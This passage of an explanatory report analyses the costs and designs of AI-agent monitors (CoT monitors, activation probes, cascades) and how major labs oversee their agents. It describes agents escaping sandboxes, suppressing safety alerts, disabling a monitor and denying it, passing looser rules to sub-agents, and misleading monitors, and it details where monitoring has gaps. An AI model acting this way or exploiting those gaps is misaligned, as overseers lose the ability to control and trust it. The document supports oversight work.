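The false-alarm rates could not be matched for one agent, Muse, because many of the monitor's scores were tied. The monitor's rate was 1.5% and the probe's was 9%, so the comparison favors the probe there. A planned test of whether the probe would prevent more violations than the monitor found no advantage, so the reason to use the probe at this point in the run is its speed.

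### What this does to a 200-action task

Suppose the gpt-oss agent needs 200 actions to finish a job, at 5.8 seconds each.

| Checks | Added time | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | about 19 minutes |
| Blocking monitor check on every action | 110 minutes | about 129 minutes |
| Blocking monitor check on 5% of actions | 5.5 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| Probe on every action | 6 to 19 seconds | under 20 minutes |

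Checking every action makes this job take nearly seven times as long. The same checks would only roughly double the time for the Qwen agent, from 100 minutes to 210, because it already takes 30 seconds a turn.

An asynchronous check doesn't delay the agent, but its verdict arrives after the agent has taken more actions. The gpt-oss agent takes 5.7 more turns during a 33-second call and nine or ten during a 55-second call. If the flagged action was a deletion, the agent may already have taken several more steps that depend on the result.

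Even this assumes that the monitor can keep up with the agent. If the monitor handled one call at a time, it would finish the last check 110 minutes after the start, about an hour and a half after the agent had finished. To keep the lag at five or six actions, it needs to run about six calls at once. With batching, each call takes 3.2 GPU-seconds, so one H100 could serve fewer than two such agents.

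The two kinds of check can work together. The software can let the agent continue while the monitor reads, then hold any irreversible action until all pending verdicts have arrived. The agent waits only before those actions, although the developer still pays for a check on every action.

Wang and colleagues reported much smaller delays for their step-by-step monitor, which reads while the model writes. In one test on DeepSeek-V3.2, a run with the monitor took 4% longer than normal. But all their timings come from models under attack, and the monitor cut some of those runs short, so the figure is weak evidence about the overhead on an ordinary run. In the case described earlier, where a loop reached the monitor as one long step, the run took 50.06 seconds instead of 41.92.

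A monitor can also save time. One attack trapped a small DeepSeek model in a loop that lasted more than 428 seconds without the monitor and under 4 seconds with it.

### Rereading the history

Many monitors receive the whole history with every new step. If each of n steps adds s tokens, the monitor reads this many in total:

tokens read = s × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

If the monitor rereads the whole trace after each step, the total number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the number of steps. With 200 steps of 500 tokens, the agent writes 100,000 tokens and the monitor reads 500 × 200 × 201 ÷ 2, or about 10 million. With 400 steps, the agent writes twice as much and the monitor reads four times as much, about 40 million tokens.

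Caching removes most of this repetition. The system keeps the intermediate results for text the monitor has already processed, so the next call processes only the new text. In the example, the monitor would process each of the agent's 100,000 tokens once, plus its own instructions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic classifier that checks a response in small batches of tokens while the model is still writing it. Every check takes the full conversation into account, and according to the paper, caching makes this feasible without significant overhead.

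The saving depends on the start of the input staying exactly the same. The monitor's instructions should come first, followed by the history in order, with the newest step at the end. If the software shortens the history by summarising old steps, the monitor must reprocess everything after the change. The stored results also take up GPU memory while the agent works. Each new token still draws on all the earlier ones, so the work per token rises slowly as the trace grows.

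Caching doesn't reduce the number of tokens a monitor writes in its verdict. A monitor that writes 1,823 tokens for each of 200 actions writes about 365,000 in total, more than three times as many as the agent. Caching roughly halved the computation per action when Fayyazi and colleagues' monitor watched Gemma-4, but it would hardly have changed the 33 seconds, because the monitor spent so little of that time reading.

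On long traces, caching matters more for delay. At the rough reading speed above, a monitor without a cache would spend about 13 seconds rereading 100,000 tokens by the end of the 200-step task before producing any output. With a cache, it would read only the 500 new tokens, which takes less than a tenth of a second.

### Smaller monitors and shorter inputs

A smaller monitor reads and writes faster because the GPU has fewer parameters to fetch and multiply, but its loss of accuracy may not show up in tests on short texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared Google's Gemini models as detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. On short attacks, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% and the larger Flash missed 9%. When the researchers buried the attack in a very long prompt, Flash Lite missed 55% and Flash missed 6%. Gemini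 2.5 Pro, the largest of the three, missed 13%, so a bigger monitor isn't always better. These were user requests rather than reasoning traces, but a monitor for agents also has to find one bad passage in a lot of ordinary text.

A developer can also keep the large model and drop the written verdict. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) gave their language-model monitors two ready-made answers and measured which one the model assigned a higher probability, so the monitor only had to read, not write. However, a monitor used this way can't reason through a difficult case, and a reviewer gets a score with no explanation. Anthropic's single-token filter for Claude Code blocked far more harmless actions than the version that reasoned, which suggests that removing the reasoning can increase false alarms.

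A monitor can also save time by reading only recent text. If the monitor in the 200-step example read only the last ten steps each time, it would read just under 1 million tokens instead of 10 million. But a moving window changes the start of the input at every call, so the monitor can't reuse its cache. With a working cache, a monitor that reads the full history processes only about 100,000 new tokens, so the window can take more compute while giving the monitor less information. A window makes more sense when the history no longer fits in the monitor's input or in memory.

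Missing context can seriously weaken a monitor. Anthropic's previous safeguard used one classifier for the user's prompt and another that received only the model's response. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past it with responses that looked harmless on their own. A single classifier that received both together had about half the rate of serious weaknesses but used 50% more compute. Context may not explain the whole improvement, because the new classifier was also a larger model than the old response classifier. The comparison also relies on small numbers, since testers found only 13 serious weaknesses in the old system and 2 in the new one.

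### Checking fewer actions

Random sampling reduces the average delay in proportion to the reduction in checks, but it is a poor way to stop a single harmful action. If the monitor checks 5% of actions and has 90% recall, it stops a given harmful action 4.5% of the time. If the agent misbehaves 20 times in a run, the chance of catching it at least once rises to about 60%, assuming the checks are independent. Sampling therefore works better for finding repeated misbehaviour and estimating how common it is.

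Catching an agent once may not be enough, because an agent that still has the same goal and history tends to try again. Fayyazi and colleagues altered the agent's internal states and had it rewrite its turn when their probe flagged an action. After a single intervention, 70% of the prevented violations came back later in the run in Gemma-4, compared with 16% in gpt-oss. When the researchers applied the check to every action instead, the share of Gemma-4 runs with a violation fell from 68% to 15%.

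A developer can instead use the 5% of checks on actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending a message or moving money. This adds the same 5.5 minutes, but it covers the actions for which a late verdict would be useless. If ten such actions were spread evenly through the 200-step task, the monitor could read everything the agent had written so far at each check, for a total of about 550,000 tokens even without a cache.

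The weakness is the rule that decides which actions to check. Editing a settings file looks reversible, but the edit may trigger an automatic release to customers. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, but a later, unchecked action can then leak the contents. The rule has to cover what an action sets off, which is often hard to tell from the tool's name.

### What activation probes cost

A probe avoids both reading and writing as separate steps. The agent model has to compute its internal states anyway to produce its text, and a simple probe only multiplies those numbers by a set of learned weights and adds them up. Cunningham and colleagues give the cost for a probe that uses every layer of a model:

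operations per token = 2 × number of layers × numbers per layer

Processing 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

Published times for probes vary widely because researchers count different things. *MCAIR* (2026), which monitors agents through their internal states, reports less than 0.2 milliseconds per model call, but this covers only scoring the states after the system has captured them. Fayyazi and colleagues measured 32 to 97 milliseconds, which includes an extra pass through the agent model to obtain the states. A company that builds the probe into the software running its model could avoid most of that time. A customer of a hosted model usually can't use a probe because the provider doesn't share the internal states.

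Probes need little compute, but results are mixed on whether they detect as much as language-model monitors. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations where a mistake could do serious harm. The probes used about a millionth of the compute of language-model monitors, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the best probe caught 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reported that probes did better than GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini in preliminary tests on harmful prompts. Those models are all old now, so the comparison may overstate how well probes would do against current ones.

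Long inputs are a problem for probes too. A probe scores each token and then combines the scores. If it averages them, a short harmful passage barely changes the result among hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens. One averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of those in very long prompts. If the probe takes the highest score instead, every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm, and one such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers' preferred probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest of those averages. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, although they had trained it only on shorter text.

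A probe that runs while the model writes has a similar problem with brief spikes, since one high score could stop the response. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores with a running average, so the system has to store only one number between tokens.

A more basic limitation is that a probe needs labelled examples. Fayyazi and colleagues trained theirs on actions from their own set of tasks, while the CoT monitor had only instructions. They then tried the probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in an agent's tool results. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless calls, the probe caught only 7% to 9% of the calls that carried out an attack, no better than chance. The probe seems to detect whether the agent believes an action is unauthorised, and these agents mistook the planted instruction for the user's own request. After the researchers retrained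 the probe on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it caught 88% to 89%.

Retraining took minutes, but it needed labelled examples of the attack. The researchers didn't test agents trained to hide their intentions from the probe.

### Cheap checks first

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and a slower one on a small share. Its average cost is:

average cost = cost of first check + share escalated × cost of second check

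The same formula gives the average delay. If a probe takes 0.1 seconds and passes 5% of actions to a monitor that takes 33 seconds, the average is 0.1 + 0.05 × 33, or about 1.8 seconds per action. The 200-action task would take about 25 minutes, almost the same as with a random 5% sample, but the monitor would check the actions most likely to be harmful.

The share of actions escalated can vary a lot between agents. On AgentDojo, the retrained probe flagged 2.8% of Gemma-4's actions and 16% of gpt-oss's. If every flagged action went to the 33-second monitor, the gpt-oss agent's time would rise from 19 minutes to about 37.

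Cascades already have a record in screening users' conversations for misuse. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's first classifiers against requests for dangerous information raised compute costs by 23.7%. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives a similar figure, about 25%, for using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues compared three later designs with the previous pair of classifiers, whose compute they set at 100:

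| Design | Relative compute | Ordinary requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The cascade accounts for only part of the fall from 150 to 27.8. Its first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the first stage made up 77% of the total. The updated second classifier would have cut compute threefold if used alone, so the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

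Replacing the first classifier with a probe meant that the first stage needed almost no compute. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused only 0.05%. The low rate of weaknesses is less certain than the compute saving because it is based on a single serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

In a cascade, the second check runs only on cases the first one flags, so it can't raise recall, and the first threshold has to be low. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that their probes would suit the first check at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, where recall is much higher, but the second check would then have to handle a large share of the traffic.

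Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead. The probe's classification stands when its score is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the cases in between. The language model can correct both false alarms and misses among those cases, but not a harmful case that the probe scores very low. With Flash as the language model, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

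Combining the scores can also help. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier agreed less than two classifiers did, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Their final system weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. This is some evidence that checks with different inputs share fewer errors, as suggested earlier.

These production figures all concern users who seek dangerous help, and none measures how well a cascade detects signs of intent in an agent's reasoning. The compute formula also applies there, but the share escalated and the recall may differ.

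A person may have to make the final decision, and that can take much longer than waiting for any model. Fayyazi and colleagues tested a cascade in which the probe's repeated flags went to a model that could approve the action, refuse it or pass it to a person. The model passed 25% of 608 logged requests to a person. Muse, the agent that triggered the most requests, averaged about one request for every two harmless tasks. At the 25% rate, a person would have to step in on roughly one harmless task in eight. The researchers replayed recorded requests instead of running the cascade live, so they didn't measure how long the agent would have waited for an answer.

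## How developers use it on working agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. It read everything the agent had seen and done in each session, including its tool calls and chain of thought. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest came mostly from custom or local set-ups that the monitoring didn't yet reach. The more severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

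The 99.9% figure is coverage, the share of traffic the monitor reads, not recall. OpenAI came closest to giving a recall figure when it reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, plus some behaviour they hadn't reported. This is an easy test to pass, because employees can only report what they notice.

The monitor caught agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet, and writing text meant to manipulate the user. In one session, after being asked "What is the time" hundreds of times, an agent began demanding that the user delete a folder of login keys. People disagreed about the agent's motive even though the monitor had its full reasoning. OpenAI attributed the demands to extreme confusion, while some readers thought the agent was trying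 to end the conversation.

OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging. It said its agents were too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task, but that it had seen no sign of motives beyond the task.

### A monitor from the same family

Some readers objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor itself. If that model began to scheme, the copy acting as monitor might decide not to report it.

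OpenAI's monitoring staff agreed that collusion was a risk they needed to measure. They still preferred the most powerful model as the main monitor, partly because most of the misalignment they saw was an obsession with completing the task or appearing to. They also ran several monitors, including older models, over every session.

The reply works well for the misbehaviour OpenAI had seen. If an agent cuts corners to finish its own task, a second copy assigned to find misbehaviour has no obvious reason to cover for it. The reply is weaker for scheming, because the evidence that scheming was absent came largely from those same monitors. Two models from one family can also share a blind spot without colluding, as AISI warned about its own tests of OpenAI's models. Using older models from the same company as monitors may reduce this problem but is unlikely to remove it.

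Another reader asked how OpenAI had tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The staff replied that an agent would first have to devise such an attack, and that the monitor should detect this because models had little control over their reasoning. They also called deliberate testing a high priority. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra had far more control over its reasoning, so the argument that the monitor would detect an agent devising an attack is no longer very reassuring.

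People can't take over the reading because agents can produce too much text. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. METR's small team used AI models for much of the reading, spent roughly $400,000 on them, and was still unsure whether its findings were reliable.

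### The evaluations that nobody was monitoring

The July incident began in an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), agents running on a research model bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials. OpenAI had no misalignment monitor running on these evaluations, so better monitor recall would not have helped.

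OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains the gap. The company had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools.

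The new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the model use it covers, though this varies a good deal between workloads. A monitor that reasons about every action would take far more compute, so OpenAI uses a cascade.

### The October system, layer by layer

OpenAI described the expanded system on 29 October 2026. It has four automated layers, numbered from 0 to 3, followed by human responders.

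Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI tunes to catch as much as possible, accepting extra false alarms. The company is still assessing whether the probes can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.

Developers use the random sample mainly to estimate how much the probes miss. If the next layer finds three real problems in the sample, the unflagged traffic probably contains about 60, of which 57 went unreviewed. An estimate based on three cases is rough, and it leaves out any problem that the next layer also fails to recognise.

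Frontier reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip Layer 0. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. A language model therefore reviews all of this traffic, which takes more compute but keeps a miss by the probes from ending the review.

The language model in Layer 1 reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It has the same context the agent had when it acted. Diario TI reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more than monitors built on the related models Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this advantage came from tuning the monitor's instructions for Sol. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but its October post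 gives no detection rates.

On the two workloads that skip the probes, Layer 1 runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context. A single turn can include many tool calls, so a check at the end may come long after the action that matters. OpenAI is moving towards a maximum gap of 30 minutes between checks, during which an agent that acts every six seconds would take 300 actions.

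If Layer 1 flags something, Layer 2 sends an investigating agent to reconstruct what happened. The investigator can read the monitored agent's whole history, including parts it has since summarised, and can check what an evaluation was meant to test. It can also write and run code in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as an agent escaping its sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even when it poses no immediate danger.

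Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. It compares the agent's record with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs and reports of earlier incidents. This makes the later stages less dependent on what the agent writes, because a network log can show an unauthorised connection that the agent never mentions in its reasoning. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. For work that skips Layer 3, the Layer 2 investigator can alert a person directly.

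The October system covers more than the March one. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, it covers all internal Codex traffic and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. It also covers most work with models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

METR and Redwood Research tested the version in use before the expansion and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them, but the testers did not assess the later changes. OpenAI has also reported gaps in coverage.

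### How quickly people hear about a problem

OpenAI has published several response times, which differ in how much they prove:

| What OpenAI reports | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alert in a replay of the July incident | About 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and over 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face | The company's own simulation, with no published independent check |
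| Alert in a September training run | Within 15 minutes, with a person starting to review it 3 minutes later | A real incident, as reported by OpenAI |
| Delivery of a high-priority alert to staff | Usually within 15 minutes of the first alert | A description of normal operation, where paging is on |
| End of model output after a decision to stop | At most 35 seconds | A stated limit, for research infrastructure only |

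For the replay, OpenAI ran its new monitors on the recorded behaviour from July, and it believes the warning would have given staff time to interrupt the agents before they reached outside services. The result shows that the new system can recognise this incident, but OpenAI had already studied the incident when it expanded the system, so a new kind of incident would be a harder test. The replay also can't show how quickly staff would have understood the warning and acted on it.

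The time of day matters too. OpenAI gets too many false alarms to page people around the clock for everything:

| Workload | First layer | When alerts page staff |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Layer 1 | At any hour |
| Evaluations | Layer 0 | During working hours |
| Internal Codex use | Layer 1 | Paging switched off |

The July agents were in an evaluation. Under the paging rules that Diario TI reports, an alert at 6 pm on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 am on Monday, which is about twice the 30-hour warning in the replay. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically, so that work would not continue during the wait. OpenAI is also building a safeguard that pauses activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. In August, it had said it expected its teams to do this themselves.

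The September case is better evidence because the monitor was working live. A model in a training run used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Staff could investigate during the run, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened its containment.

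This was also one of the most favourable settings, since frontier training is the only work where an alert can page someone at any hour. The monitor detected the breach but did not prevent it. The model had internet access for up to 15 minutes before the alert and up to 18 minutes before anyone began looking into it, although the harm seems to have been limited.

Once someone decides to stop a run, it stops quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and can halt them. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works. Every job has an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. When a monitor or a person orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and rejects its later requests. The delay of up to 35 seconds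 comes from a cache that handles the large number of requests. If Control Room fails, it rejects all requests.

Thirty-five seconds is about 3% of the 18 minutes that passed in September before a person began the review, so earlier detection would save far more time than a faster stop. Control Room works by cutting off the model's output, so it can't undo a completed action, and a program the agent has already started would presumably keep running until something else stopped it.

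### Alerts and checks that block

The four layers are asynchronous, so an alert usually concerns something the agent has already done. OpenAI says it chose this design because training doesn't have to wait for each investigation and the company can keep flags out of the reward.

In its account of how it manages risk, OpenAI lists blocking safeguards separately from monitoring. One of these safeguards, Auto-Review, can refuse an action before the agent carries it out, and OpenAI requires it for all internal Codex use. The distinction matters most on Codex traffic, where paging is off, so staff can't count on an immediate alert.

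Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases in which alerts alone weren't enough. In the first, a researcher told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post anything in Slack while it gathered employee feedback. The agent first decided that this rule didn't apply to automatic safety alerts, but then reversed that decision and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them.

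In the second case, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system from existing code. The agent had already been told never to disable the monitor, but it passed a looser version of that instruction to a second agent, and both then treated the monitor as optional. The finished work had no monitor, but when the user asked whether the agent had removed it, the agent said no.

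Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, and the system didn't automatically stop either run. Both agents were doing ordinary engineering work. Before disabling the monitor, both considered in their reasoning whether it should stay on, but that evidence is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

OpenAI has since given Auto-Review specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, so in these cases it either didn't examine the changes or didn't recognise them as attempts to do that. OpenAI doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. It plans to rerun the agents from the same point and study their internal states to learn whether they misunderstood the purpose of monitoring or tend to evade it.

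The company also found several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new workload with monitoring switched off. The monitor could still read the first agent but not the work it had started. A more robust design would not let the agent decide whether a workload is monitored. OpenAI plans to require a safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to terminate any workload that falls short. Control Room would be a natural place to enforce this rule because it checks every request at a point that doesn't depend on the code an agent may be editing.

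### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) compares what three companies had disclosed by 30 October. The table combines that comparison with the details above.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All internal Codex traffic, and all training runs and evaluations of Astra-level models | Most high-risk internal use, by its own account, with some traffic only sampled | About a million coding tasks in a prototype, plus a live monitor for one agent |
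| Timing | During long runs and at the end of each turn | Afterwards, from transcripts | Asynchronous in the prototype, live for the Gemini Spark agent |
| Power to stop | Automatic pauses for some critical alerts, and Auto-Review before an action | None from a review of finished transcripts | Not disclosed in detail |

Anthropic's August risk report describes an automated system that reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact. The company says the system can read most high-risk use, but gives no percentages. It reviews only a 0.2% sample of part of its traffic, and that part included several incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. At that rate, an agent would have to misbehave in about 350 transcripts before the sample had an even chance of including one of them.

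Developers can take a long time to discover what an agent has done. In October, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its models, including what was reportedly a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. METR's review of the August report also found that human review ran days behind. METR concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of the safeguards.

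Anthropic's monitors are weaker than the models they read, while OpenAI prefers to use its strongest models as monitors. A weaker monitor may be less likely to collude with the agent, but it may also miss more, as OpenAI's comparison of Sol with its sibling models suggests. Running several monitors on each session, as OpenAI does, seems the better approach, provided that a flag from any one of them is enough to trigger a closer look.

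METR also found an unusually clear case of reasoning that misled a monitor. In an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it couldn't. The reasoning probably contained a justification that the monitor accepted. This is a single incident, but it is consistent with AISI's result with GPT-6.2 Astra.

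OpenAI's cascade could have the same weakness. Layer 1 checks the reasoning together with the actions, and only Layer 3 uses the network logs. If a plausible justification keeps Layer 1 from raising a flag, the case never reaches Layer 3, where the logs might contradict that justification. The separate action-only check suggested earlier would give such cases a second chance to be flagged.

Google DeepMind's June roadmap treats its agents as possible insider threats and proposes judging a monitor by coverage, detection and response time. Reporting all three together is useful because a failure in any one can make the other two irrelevant. For example, the July evaluations had no coverage, and nobody responded to the suppressed Slack alerts.

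DeepMind tested a prototype on about a million coding tasks and used what it learned to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. It says most flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeager agents rather than hostile intent, which resembles what OpenAI found in March. DeepMind hasn't said which parts of the roadmap are in use, and Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's monitoring.

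Both companies have described probe-based cascades for their customers' traffic, but those don't fill these gaps. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) points out that they check for misuse by people, not misbehaviour by the model.

### What customers can do

Customers who can't read a hosted model's raw reasoning may still benefit from the provider's monitor. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users of Astra models that OpenAI may pause or end a conversation in ChatGPT, Codex or the API when the agent seems to have misread its instructions while handling sensitive data or making destructive changes.

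For API customers, the protection depends on how their software calls the model, as OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains:

| How the software calls the model | Monitored | Can be stopped automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that links requests in one conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Yes | No, but the customer can receive alerts |
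| Chat Completions API | No | No |

Two customers with the same model and agent could therefore have quite different protection. Choosing a set-up from the first row is one of the simplest steps a customer can take. The customer also has to sign up for alerts, since OpenAI's reviewers don't routinely look at flagged cases from outside the company.

An alert contains much less than OpenAI's staff would see in an internal case. It may include a category for the concern, but not a transcript or full report. It may include no reason at all, particularly for customers whose agreements prevent OpenAI from retaining their data. The customer has to find the affected session and work out what happened from its own records, so it should log every tool call and result.

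OpenAI advises customers to stop all further actions in an affected conversation and not to retry automatically, while Claude Code lets the agent look for a safer approach after a refusal. The difference makes sense because a Claude Code refusal comes before the action, whereas OpenAI's monitoring may flag an action that has already run. An automatic retry could repeat the damage before anyone has looked at it.

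A blocking CoT monitor needs access to the raw reasoning and control over tool calls. The provider has the reasoning, but the customer's software often carries out the calls. In that case, the customer can delay a call for as long as it likes but can't read the reasoning behind it. It also can't wait for the provider to clear the call, because OpenAI's documentation describes alerts for suspected problems but no signal that an action has passed the check.

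Customers therefore need their own blocking check for actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI recommends human approval for consequential actions. A customer with too many of these for people to review could screen them with an action-only monitor, like the one in Claude Code, and send only the flagged calls to a person.

Summaries can still provide warnings. If one mentions skipping tests or using someone else's password, the software should hold the next tool call. But a harmless summary isn't a good reason to let a suspicious call through. A customer who needs the full reasoning for especially sensitive work can use a provider that returns it, or run an open-weight model and monitor the raw text.
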